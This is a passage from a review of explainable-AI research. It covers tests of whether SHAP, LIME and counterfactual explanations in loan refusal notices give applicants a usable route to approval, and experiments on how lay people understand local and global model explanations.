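Cheon and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets. HELOC is the FICO data on home-equity credit lines that IBM used in its credit tutorial, and here it was reduced to 5,842 applications without missing values. German Credit dates from 1994 and covers 1,000 applicants, while Give Me Some Credit covers 120,268 borrowers. For each dataset they trained several models, including a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and then worked out what each refused person could do about the refusal.

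| Data and model | One change is enough | Several changes needed | No route to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

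The last column matters most for whether the law helps applicants. On HELOC, more than one in five people refused by the logistic regression could not have gained approval through any permitted change. A list of reasons might lead these people to spend months on improvements that could not get them approved. In one such case, the SHAP explanation listed the average age of the person's accounts and the share of their revolving credit in use, both of which a borrower might expect to improve with patience and care.

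The share of refused people with no route to approval can also depend heavily on the lender's choice of model. On HELOC, switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised it from 22.2% to 53.1%. XGBoost was no better at ranking new applicants by risk, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.785 compared with 0.788 for logistic regression, so a lender that compared the models only on accuracy could miss the difference.

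### How often the listed reasons would work

With logistic regression on the HELOC data, 92.7% of the LIME explanations and 77.3% of the SHAP explanations that lenders would put in their letters contained no feature that would have led to approval if the applicant had changed it alone.

These percentages cover everyone the model refused, including the 59.0% for whom no single change would have worked. No list of individual features could have helped those people, so it is unfair to count them all as failures of SHAP. A better test is how often the explanation included the right feature for people who could have been approved by changing just one. Dividing Cheon and colleagues' figures gives the following results for logistic regression.

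| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | LIME without unchangeable features | SHAP without unchangeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 18% | 55% | 57% | 72% |
| German Credit | 11% | 0% | 55% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 48% | 73% | 61% | 92% |

SHAP did much better on HELOC by this measure than by the headline figure, but it still failed for almost half of the people it could have helped, and for all those it could have helped on German Credit.

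The last two columns show the results when the lender removes features that nobody can change, such as age, and then takes the top four of the rest. This helped in every case in the table, and on Give Me Some Credit it brought SHAP close to the best possible result. On German Credit, where only 9 of the 36 features counted as changeable, about half of the people still received a list with no feature that would work.

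Even a list that includes a useful feature may mix it with useless ones, so an applicant who reads four reasons cannot tell which one to act on. After the repair, only 0.2% of SHAP explanations for the HELOC logistic regression consisted entirely of features that would work alone. On Give Me Some Credit, the figure was 22.8%.

In 100% of cases, explanations based on responsiveness scores listed only features whose change could lead to approval. This is true by construction, since the method leaves out every feature with a score of zero and the test uses the same score. The reduction in the explanations' length is more informative. With logistic regression on HELOC, 41.0% of refused people received a list, with an average of 2.3 features, and the other 59.0% received none.

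### Misleading directions and amounts

An explanation can identify the right feature to change and still lead the applicant to change it in the wrong direction. To study this, Cheon and colleagues trained another XGBoost model on Give Me Some Credit, this time keeping income, debt and similar features as ordinary numbers. The model refused 23,459 people.

Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP explanations, and changing it could lead to approval in 20.6% of those. But in 10.7% of cases, the change would work only if the person earned less. One applicant earned 4,100 a month and could have got the loan by earning at least 581 less. Applicants would be unlikely to guess this from a refusal letter that listed "monthly income" as a reason.

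Credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a person is using, caused a different problem. One applicant was using 99% of her credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, or at anything from just above zero to about 50%. It would still have refused her at 55%, even though using less credit is usually considered better for personal finances.

Cheon and colleagues then counted the explanations that an applicant could safely follow without further information. They looked for features where a change would work on its own, would keep working beyond some threshold, and had to be in the direction most people would expect. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME explanations contained any such feature, and none consisted entirely of them.

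These cases reflect problems with the model as much as with the explanations. A rule that refuses someone for earning too much is probably an accident of the training data, and the lender should want to remove it anyway. The lender could use a logistic regression, in which each feature always moves the score in the same direction, or train XGBoost with a constraint that prevents extra income from raising the predicted risk. Without such a constraint, a notice needs to state both the direction and the amount.

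### What counts as a possible change

All of these results come from calculations, and no applicant received a letter, tried to follow it or applied again. The tests therefore measure whether a list contains a route to approval, not whether a person would notice, understand or manage to take it.

The main tests also simplified the features. They reduced income to three yes-or-no questions about whether a person earned at least 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 a month. This makes it possible to check every change, but someone earning 3,100 looks the same as someone earning 4,900, who is much closer to the next band.

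Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that they considered impossible for anyone, so a person earning under 3,000 a month could switch to earning over 10,000. In the HELOC data, raising the average age of one's accounts from under three years to over seven counts as a change, although it might take years. They acknowledge that real applicants face more obstacles than this, so the 41.0% who could be approved with one change is probably too high.

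In the test with ordinary numbers, the permitted range for monthly income ran from zero to about 3 million. If the program draws incomes evenly from that range, over 99% of the draws will be above 10,000 a month. The program tried 500 changes per feature, which is fairly sure to detect any effect that covers more than 1% of the range. For income, 1% is about 30,000 a month, more than nearly all applicants earn. So the score could miss a realistic raise that would change the decision only within a narrow band, and it could be raised by incomes that hardly anyone could reach.

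Other assumptions were too strict. In the German data, Cheon and colleagues treated the size and length of the loan as unchangeable. Yet asking to borrow less or repay sooner may be the easiest change an applicant can make, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues allowed a smaller loan in their tests. SHAP's complete failure on this dataset might have looked less severe if these features had counted as changeable.

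In at least part of their analysis, Cheon and colleagues ranked features by the size of their contribution and ignored whether it helped or hurt the applicant. A lender should first drop the features that helped, since they can't be reasons for refusal, and this might change the top four. The researchers also used their own models, and it is unknown how often real letters fail in this way. But the tests show that a lender can follow the common procedure correctly and still send most refused applicants a list that would not help them.

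### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used counterfactual searches to test whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a refusal. A feature is necessary if changing it alone can reverse the decision. It is sufficient if the refusal stands whenever that feature keeps its value, however the others change.

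In this sense, Bob's debt and his income were each necessary for the refusal, but neither was sufficient, because changing either one could have got him the loan.

On census income data, Lending Club loans and the German credit data, the top features from LIME and SHAP were often neither necessary nor sufficient. This supports Cheon and colleagues' main finding, since a feature is necessary if changing it alone would change the decision. US law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. If a feature is not sufficient, the lender might have approved someone with exactly the same value, so calling it the reason for the refusal is at best incomplete.

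SHAP was not designed to distinguish features that are sufficient for a decision from features that are necessary for it. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' card-fraud example, the two features were whether a payment was made abroad and whether it was made at a casino. The SHAP values were the same whether the bank flagged payments with either feature or only payments with both.

### Errors and discrimination

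Lenders who send SHAP-based lists can reasonably argue that recourse is only one purpose of a refusal notice. Cheon and colleagues themselves list two others: revealing that a protected characteristic influenced the decision, or that the lender relied on wrong information. For these purposes an applicant may need to know about features she can't change.

Their example of a hopeless application shows why. It uses 160 invented borrowers, described by whether they are 60 or older and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. The most accurate rule for these data approves only people under 60 with that much in savings. A 65-year-old with those savings is refused and can do nothing to change the decision.

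Both of her responsiveness scores are zero, so she would receive no list. SHAP, with comparison values drawn from all 160 people, gives her age a contribution of −0.41 and her savings +0.16, relative to an average approval rate of 0.25. A letter based on SHAP would list her age. She couldn't act on that to get the loan, but she would learn that the lender had counted her age against her, and could ask whether that was allowed. US law permits lenders to consider age in some scoring systems but restricts how they use it.

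Cheon and colleagues propose withholding explanations from people who have no route to approval and alerting the developers or regulators instead. In the United States that would probably break the law, because lenders must give reasons to everyone they refuse and may not leave out a principal one. This is a serious objection to using responsiveness scores on their own, and it also applies to the simpler fix of removing unchangeable features from a SHAP list. A lender could comply and still help applicants by sending one list of the main reasons for the refusal and another of any changes that would have led to approval.

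The defence is weaker for errors in the data. Suppose Bob earns £55,000 but the bank has recorded £40,000. With the correct income, his score would be 0.46 and the bank would approve him. Yet £40,000 is exactly average, so income contributes nothing to his score and a SHAP-based letter leaves it out. Bob would check the debt listed in the letter, which the bank recorded correctly. Contributions can help applicants find errors that make them look unusual, but can miss errors that make a strong applicant look ordinary. Bob would be better off with a copy of the data the bank used. Even if the letter listed "income", he couldn't spot the mistake without seeing the figure.

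Cheon and colleagues rightly argue that lenders have better tools for addressing discrimination than refusal notices, such as audits of the whole model. But lenders need a reason to use them, and the CFPB's April 2026 rule removed one by ending liability under Regulation B for practices that appear neutral but have unequal effects on different groups. Hosie and colleagues conclude that lenders may now face claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only where there is evidence of intentional bias. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed with three other organisations, challenges the rule in court.

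Refusal letters would be a poor substitute for those audits. If a model disadvantages a minority through postcodes, an applicant may read "area of residence" without knowing that it stands in for race. Detecting the pattern requires records of decisions about thousands of people and the groups they belong to, which no individual applicant has.

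## Experiments comparing local and global explanations with lay participants

The tests on lending data had no human participants, but other researchers have tested local and global explanations on people, mostly students and crowd workers (people paid to do short tasks online).

### Familiarity with the subject

Wang and Yin randomly divided people into five groups. One group saw only a model's predictions. Each of the others also saw one type of explanation: global feature importance, feature contributions, similar past cases or counterfactuals. Only the feature-importance group had a global explanation.

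The experiment used two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Each person judged 32 cases, including some where the model was confident and some where it wasn't. They gave an answer, saw the model's prediction, and answered again. A final questionnaire measured what they had learned about the model and how well they thought they understood it.

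According to Wang and Yin, a good explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it is uncertain, and support calibrated trust, which means relying on the model when it is right but not when it is wrong. They found that many of the explanations did none of these things on the forest task. On the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of the three aims than the other explanations. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, although they are supposed to resemble the way people explain decisions to each other. A longer journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), covers three experiments and reports the same advantage for feature contributions even when the model was complex.

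A likely reason is that people need some knowledge of the subject to judge a feature's contribution. Someone who reads that a defendant's earlier convictions raised his risk score can compare this with what they already believe about crime. Most people don't know whether a plot's elevation should count towards a prediction of spruce, so they can't tell a sensible contribution from a strange one.

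However, Wang and Yin randomly assigned the explanations but not people's familiarity with the subject. The two tasks also differ in their data and in how much people care about the outcome, and any of these differences could have affected the results. Ziadeh and Knoche cite the experiment to support giving experts global explanations, but its clearest result favours a local explanation.

### When the model is right and when it is wrong

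Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from two of their earlier experiments, in which 146 people decided on loan applications and 96 screened job candidates. Everyone saw the model's recommendation and its confidence level. Some also saw feature contributions, which Cau and Spano call local explanations, and others saw what they call model-centric explanations.

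In the 1,066 decisions where the model's recommendation was right, local explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46 (p = .030), and high confidence multiplied them by 2.83. The published coefficients imply the following rates of correct decisions.

| Model's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

When the model is right, a correct decision is one that agrees with it. An explanation that made people more willing to accept any recommendation would produce the same improvement, so it matters how people decided when the model was wrong.

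Cau and Spano examined this only for wrong recommendations with low confidence, which left 133 decisions. They did not analyse cases where the model was wrong but confident, although these may be the most likely to mislead people. The effect of the explanations depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, measured here with six questions. Local explanations were associated with copying fewer of the model's mistakes among people who scored low and more among people who scored high. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = .041).

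This is surprising, because people who like to think hard might be expected to notice bad advice. Cau and Spano suggest that these participants may have used the details in the explanation to persuade themselves to accept the advice.

The size of the effect is unclear because the over-reliance rates in the paper's text do not match those implied by its coefficient table, which uses the hiring task as its baseline.

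| Need for cognition | Explanation | Over-reliance in the text | Over-reliance implied by the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Local | 24% | 80% |

Only the direction of the crossover is usable, because it is the same in both sets of figures. Even that rests on a small sample whose size is unexplained. Each of the 146 people in the loan task should have seen two wrong recommendations with low confidence, which would make 292 decisions before counting the hiring task, but Cau and Spano had only 133. They may have dropped people with middling need-for-cognition scores, since their table's heading refers to the "tails" of that scale, but elsewhere they describe splitting everyone at the median.

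More seriously, the loan task did not compare local explanations with global ones. Its "model-centric" explanations were anchors, which are local. The loan data came from an earlier study of different forms of explanation, and they can show only whether people did better with SHAP contributions or with rules. The hiring task included global rules or descriptions of the model's behaviour, but Cau and Spano do not report its results separately. The odds ratio of 1.46 therefore can't be attributed to scope.

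### What people prefer and what they get wrong

Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods*, expected people new to AI to prefer local explanations because these might overwhelm them less. They surveyed 60 people, 60% of whom were AI novices. Respondents read about Mary, a graduate school applicant who hoped her high test score and glowing reference would make up for her poor grades. They rated four explanations of the university's AI system: a LIME chart and a SHAP chart for Mary's application, a global SHAP chart, and a partial dependence plot.

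The partial dependence plot got the best ratings overall, followed by LIME and then the two SHAP charts. Aechtner and colleagues report that novices liked the partial dependence plot but not the global SHAP chart, while people with more AI experience liked both. Both explanations are global, so scope does not explain the novices' preference. The plot may have appealed to them because it showed how the chance of admission changed with grades, which is easier to read than a chart of SHAP values.

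The survey measured only opinions, and respondents did not have to predict or decide anything. Aechtner and colleagues also asked people whether an explanation increased their trust, rather than comparing their trust with that of people who had seen no explanation. Ratings for the partial dependence plot and LIME were above neutral on this question, which is only weak evidence that either would make people rely on the system more.

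In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) tested people's understanding of explanations as well as their preferences. They trained small decision trees to predict whether a patient would develop coronary heart disease within ten years, and described the trees in ordinary sentences. The local explanation gave only the rule that applied to the patient. The global explanation gave every rule in the tree that led to a high-risk prediction and identified the one that applied to the patient.

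The researchers analysed responses from 49 people, each of whom saw both kinds of explanation at two levels of difficulty. The harder versions used larger trees and included rules that might seem odd, such as one that predicted high risk for someone with a normal weight. Before and after reading each explanation, participants ticked the features they thought had influenced the patient's prediction. They also rated each explanation, and the table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

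| Measure | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How understandable people found it | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| How wordy people found it | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Share of features they got wrong | 7% | 13% | 19% | 30% |

People found the global explanations about as understandable as the local ones, but made over twice as many mistakes after reading the global ones. The hardest explanation was rated the most understandable, yet participants made the most errors with it. Phrases such as "even if" caused particular trouble. When an explanation predicted high risk even if a certain feature was normal, about half the participants or more left that feature out of their answer.

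Part of the difference may come from how Sivaprasad and colleagues marked the answers. They asked participants which features had influenced a particular patient's prediction, but for the global explanations they counted every feature in the tree as correct, including those that appeared only in rules for other patients. Someone who read the global explanation carefully and ticked only the features in that patient's rule would have lost marks. The increase in errors from the easy to the hard versions is more convincing, because it also appears when the local explanations are compared with each other.

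The researchers grouped the participants by their answers and found that 11 strongly preferred local explanations, 16 strongly preferred global ones, and 22 leaned towards global ones. The groups did not differ clearly by sex, employment, student status, first language or ethnicity, so a hospital could not easily predict what a new patient would want. All three groups made more errors with the global explanations. Most participants were under 30, while the trees covered patients aged 60 to 84. Real patients might also read an explanation of their own risk more carefully.

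Participants rated how understandable an explanation was by saying how far they agreed that it helped them understand how the model would behave for another patient. A local explanation contains one rule and reveals little about patients to whom that rule doesn't apply. Yet participants gave the easy local explanation almost the same rating as the easy global one, which suggests that they overestimated how much they had learned about the model.

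### Overestimating what local explanations reveal

People tend to believe they understand how a bicycle or the tides work until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether local explanations of a model can create the same illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*.

Participants acted as private lenders choosing among loan requests. A table showed 16 applicants at a time, with each one's risk of default as estimated by a random forest model that used seven features. Based on SHAP values, the table shaded an applicant's details red if they raised the estimated risk and blue if they lowered it. Participants could also load more applicants, or invent one and see the model's prediction.

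Researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, while another 107 did the study alone online. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they also understood the effects of particular values and how features interacted.

| Stage | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
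| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a quiz of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their quiz results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the quiz questions asked for the model's prediction for a new applicant, in bands of 20 percentage points. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The supervised group got an average of 2.85 questions right and the unsupervised group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the unsupervised group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

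Comments from participants who thought aloud show how the mistake can arise. They looked for patterns in the colours and drew general rules from a few applicants. For example, they might decide that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and miss that the applicant's gender also affected the prediction. SHAP makes this more likely because it gives each feature a single number, which hides interactions. Participants usually realised that features interacted, but overestimated or underestimated how much.

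The supervised group became less confident when they had to write down how the model worked, but the unsupervised group's confidence did not fall significantly until they saw their quiz results. The supervised participants had spent almost 10 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with less than 4 for the others, and had taken longer to write their answers. Asking people to explain a model to themselves may therefore correct their overconfidence only if they make a serious effort.

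Chromik and colleagues provide good evidence that people overestimate what they learn from local explanations, but not that the explanations cause most of this overestimation. The unsupervised group already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and seeing them raised the rating by only 0.42. Nobody took the quiz without having seen explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. No group saw a global explanation, which might have produced as much overconfidence. Also, a person who rates her understanding at 4 claims only to know which features matter most, and that may not be enough to predict an applicant's risk to within 20 points.

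### Showing both kinds together

Adding a global explanation might help people who struggle to infer how a model works from individual cases. Chromik tried this in *Making SHAP Rap* (2021) with 16 people in a similar lending scenario. Below the shaded table of applicants, a chart showed how much each value of a feature had raised or lowered the model's predictions across the whole dataset. Orange marks flagged unusual contributions so that participants would not generalise from them, and short texts explained each part of the display.

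Participants could use the global chart during a quiz about six applicants chosen to be fairly typical. Even so, six of the 16 did worse than would be expected from guessing. Eleven said they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of those eleven had a lower average error than guessing would give. One participant found the colours simple and helpful at first, but then saw what looked like random connections between features. Chromik had no comparison group, so the chart may have helped some people, but it clearly did not solve the problem for everyone.

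A global explanation may also help by revealing a mistake that affects many cases. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021), Radensky, Downey and colleagues studied a tool that recommends computer-science papers. Its local explanation listed two to four of a paper's terms that had led the tool to recommend it. The global explanation listed the 80 terms that mattered most to the tool's recommendations on a topic.

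In one study, 15 researchers used the tool with each type of explanation in turn, and another 15 used it with both at once. People who had both were more confident that they could explain how the recommendations should improve, but the differences were no longer statistically significant once Radensky and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Nine of the 30 participants said they had forgotten about the local explanations or rarely used them, while one said so of the global explanation.

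A second study tested whether another 30 researchers could find the tool's errors. For example, its recommendations on misinformation in social media were almost entirely about coronavirus, so it ranked relevant papers on other kinds of misinformation low. The global list made this fairly easy to see because "covid" was one of its top terms. With only local explanations, a person would have to compare several papers to notice the pattern.

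Radensky and colleagues found no significant difference in how accurately people identified irrelevant recommendations or relevant papers that the tool would rank too low. On the misinformation topic, people with only the global explanation found the low-ranked papers faster than people with both global and local explanations. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it involved only 22 people. A follow-up study did not find that any type of explanation made people better at spotting errors under time pressure.

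Computer scientists can usually tell from a paper's title and abstract whether it is relevant, so they may not have needed an explanation. As Ziadeh and Knoche suggested, explanations may be more useful when people can't check the model's output themselves. Radensky and colleagues also cite a study by Huber and colleagues in which people evaluated AI agents best when they had both local and global explanations.

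### Separating scope from form and expertise

Most of these studies did not isolate the effect of scope, because their local and global explanations also differed in other ways. Sivaprasad and colleagues' global explanations were longer than their local ones and described different trees, while Radensky and colleagues compared explanations of a few terms with explanations of 80. If people do worse with the longer explanation, the cause could be its length rather than its scope.

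Wang and Yin came closer, because both global feature importance and feature contributions give each feature a score. But only contributions show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Their advantage on the reoffending task may therefore come from showing direction rather than from describing a single case. An experimenter could test this by noting beside each importance score whether higher values of the feature usually raise or lower the prediction.

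The result also depends on what participants are asked to do. Wang and Yin's participants judged individual defendants, so each feature's contribution to a defendant's prediction was relevant to their task. In another experiment on reoffending, summarised by Radensky and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues found that local explanations were more helpful for judging whether the model was fair in particular cases, but that people considered global ones more useful for understanding the model. A study in which participants judge only individual cases can't show that global explanations are useless to someone who has to approve or audit a model.

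These experiments provide even less evidence about domain experts, because they use "expert" and "expertise" in other senses. Wang and Yin's participants thought they knew more about reoffending than about forests, but they had not spent years assessing defendants and finding out who reoffended. Aechtner and colleagues' experts knew about AI, not admissions. Hohman and colleagues, whom Radensky and colleagues also cite, found that novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones, but their participants were people who build models.

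Radensky and colleagues' participants were the closest to domain experts, since all of them regularly read computer-science papers, but in the study that tested their accuracy, the researchers often assigned them topics outside their specialism. Chromik and colleagues point out that doctors and risk managers may reason very differently from the educated lay people they tested. An experienced loan officer might notice an implausible contribution that a crowd worker would accept, or might be better at inventing a reason for it.

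## Experiments comparing feature contributions, counterfactuals, rules and examples with lay participants

A lender can explain a single decision to an applicant with SHAP contributions, a rule, similar past cases or a counterfactual. Researchers have compared these forms of explanation on one case at a time, and the results depend on whether participants had to predict the model's output, make a decision themselves or only rate the explanation.

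### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well five types of explanation helped people predict a model's output. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other judged whether film reviews were positive. The explanations were:

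- LIME
- an anchor
- a prototype, which is a typical case that the model compares new cases with
- a path that changes one feature at a time until the output flips, and so ends in a counterfactual
- a combination of all four.

In one test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases again, with explanations, and repeated their predictions. In another test, they saw a case with its output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so participants could not do well just by working out the true answer.

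The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations.

| Explanation | Census data (both tests) | Altered cases (both datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (p = .014) | +5.3 (p = .309) |
| Anchor | +5.0 (p = .234) | +5.7 (p = .140) |
| Prototype | +1.7 (p = .711) | +9.5 (p = .032) |
| Path to a counterfactual | +5.3 (p = .271) | +2.5 (p = .667) |
| Combination | +0.3 (p = .952) | +7.4 (p = .122) |

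No method produced a significant gain on the film reviews. Only two of the 20 comparisons were significant, LIME's gain on the census data and the prototypes' gain on altered cases, and chance alone would produce about one. People also answered the same questions a second time, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But each combination of method and dataset had only about four tests on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

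One of the failures shows a general weakness of anchors, which cover only cases that satisfy their condition. The model had judged a review of "a bittersweet film" to be positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the anchor was no help with the new version. Likewise, the anchor for Bob's refusal applies to debts of at least £22,000, so he can't use it to predict what will happen if he owes £21,000.

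Participants rated LIME and the combined explanation highest, although the combined explanation had no clear effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that participants were more likely to answer correctly when they had rated an explanation highly.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, chose a more familiar subject and recruited 127 people online. A fictional app called SafeLimit used a standard formula to judge whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. The formula had five features: units of alcohol, body weight, gender, how long the person had been drinking, and whether they had a full stomach. Participants judged 40 drinkers and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group read a causal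 explanation, for example, that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged another 40 drinkers without answers or explanations.

| Measure | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements over both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (out of 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
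| Trust (out of 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, which read no explanation, but only by fewer than four of the 80 drinkers. It was much more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, though not significantly more accurate. The causal group was the least satisfied of the three, even though it was slightly more accurate than the control group. A company that used a satisfaction survey to choose between the causal explanation and the bare result would probably choose the bare result.

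The small advantage of counterfactuals may come from the extra fact they contain. The causal sentence repeats a number the participant has already seen, while the counterfactual adds a second number on the other side of the limit. An experiment would have to give both groups that second number to show that the "what if" form itself helps.

People also found some features much easier to learn about than others. They did best on gender and stomach fullness, which each have two values, and these were the only features on which they improved between the two phases. They did worse on weight, which had 36 values in the study, and drinking time, which had 60. The type of explanation made no difference to this pattern. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. But an applicant who has to act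 on the advice needs the numbers to know how far her score has to rise.

### Deciding on loan applications

Deciding whether to follow a model is a different task from predicting its output. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people with little experience of lending to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no help. Another saw a model's recommendation, its confidence, and its 83% accuracy on test data. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: a chart of SHAP contributions, an anchor rule, three similar applicants, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. Participants first practised on eight other applications and learned the right answers. In the main session, they earned 12p for each correct decision.

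Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to lead to the most accurate decisions. They had set a significance threshold of .01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and neither SHAP (p = .035) nor counterfactuals (p = .015) met it. The planned analysis therefore did not show that any one form of explanation was best.

Averaged over the eight applications, participants who saw the model's recommendations were right only 52% of the time. Copying every recommendation would have made them right 62.5% of the time, since the researchers had deliberately chosen applications so that the model was wrong on three of the eight. When the model was wrong, between 72% and 85% of participants' decisions matched its recommendation. When it was right but had low confidence, they often disagreed with it, and for one applicant most of them did.

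Counterfactuals did better in an unplanned analysis that separated cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. On the usual reading of its coefficients, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. That would be valuable, since most explanations that help people follow good advice also risk making them follow bad advice. Cau and Spano interpret the same figures differently, and suggest that counterfactuals may sometimes confuse people when the model is right. Their claim that counterfactuals improved accuracy rests on this analysis, so it needs a new experiment designed to test it. In an earlier experiment on reoffending, Wang and Yin found no sign that counterfactuals helped people tell good advice from bad.

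Cau and Spano showed similar applicants and counterfactuals in almost identical tables, with the differences from the current applicant highlighted. Only the counterfactuals had a measurable effect, so the layout can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that every counterfactual shows a change that would reverse the recommendation, whereas a similar applicant may have received the same recommendation as the current applicant.

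Participants nevertheless rated the counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than the SHAP chart. Accuracy did not depend on how much people enjoyed effortful thinking. The same researchers did report an effect of this trait in a reanalysis of local and "model-centric" explanations, but that reanalysis drew on the same loan experiment, so it isn't independent evidence.

Other experiments on decisions have found mixed results for rules and examples. Cau and Spano cite their earlier work on stock trading, in which people were more likely to follow confident but wrong advice when they saw similar examples than when they saw feature contributions or rules. They also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on predicting income, in which examples improved accuracy when the AI was right, and feature contributions tended to increase over-reliance when the AI was wrong.

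Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who read rules about what separated one recommendation from another were better at identifying the feature that had decided a recommendation, and felt they understood the app better. But they were no better at predicting the correct dose, and they tended to follow the app even when it was wrong. This is worrying because users who feel well informed have less reason to check the app's recommendations.

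### Judging images

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly, which lay people can often do by eye. Participants saw each photograph with the classifier's label and confidence. Some judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 categories of animals and objects, and others judged photographs from a set of 120 dog breeds.

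Most participants also saw an explanation. Two of the methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, show feature contributions for images as attribution maps, which highlight the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the label. The researchers dropped SHAP after a pilot because its maps were too noisy to be useful. Another group saw a map of the most prominent object, which a separate program had made without any information about the classifier. The last group saw "nearest neighbours", the three most similar training photographs with the label the classifier had chosen.

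| What people saw with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, participants shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than those shown GradCAM or the prominent-object map. On dog breeds, those shown nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those given no explanation. However, these results come from an unusual mixture of photographs. The classifier had labelled a third correctly and a third wrongly, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly so that it mislabelled them. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any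 group did on the dogs.

The results for dogs change when the adversarial images are excluded. Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy on ordinary dog photographs by weighting easy and hard cases by how often they occur. People shown nearest neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a simple program that accepted or rejected labels based on the classifier's confidence. People shown attribution maps or no explanation did worse than the program. Nearest neighbours therefore reduced accuracy only on dog images manipulated to deceive the classifier.

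This is because viewers judge the label by comparing the examples with the image. If the classifier labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, three photographs of real lorikeets make the mistake obvious, because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. If it confuses two similar breeds of dog, the photographs look almost the same as the dog being classified and seem to confirm the wrong label. IBM's credit tutorial restricted its examples in the same way, but a loan officer can't spot a wrong prediction from a visible mismatch.

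Attribution maps helped on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The classifier alone was right 80.8% of the time, people with only a confidence score 84.8%, and people with a map up to 88.8%. But a map of the prominent object also helped, although it contained no information about the classifier. Some of the benefit may therefore come from directing people's attention to the right part of the picture rather than from explaining the model.

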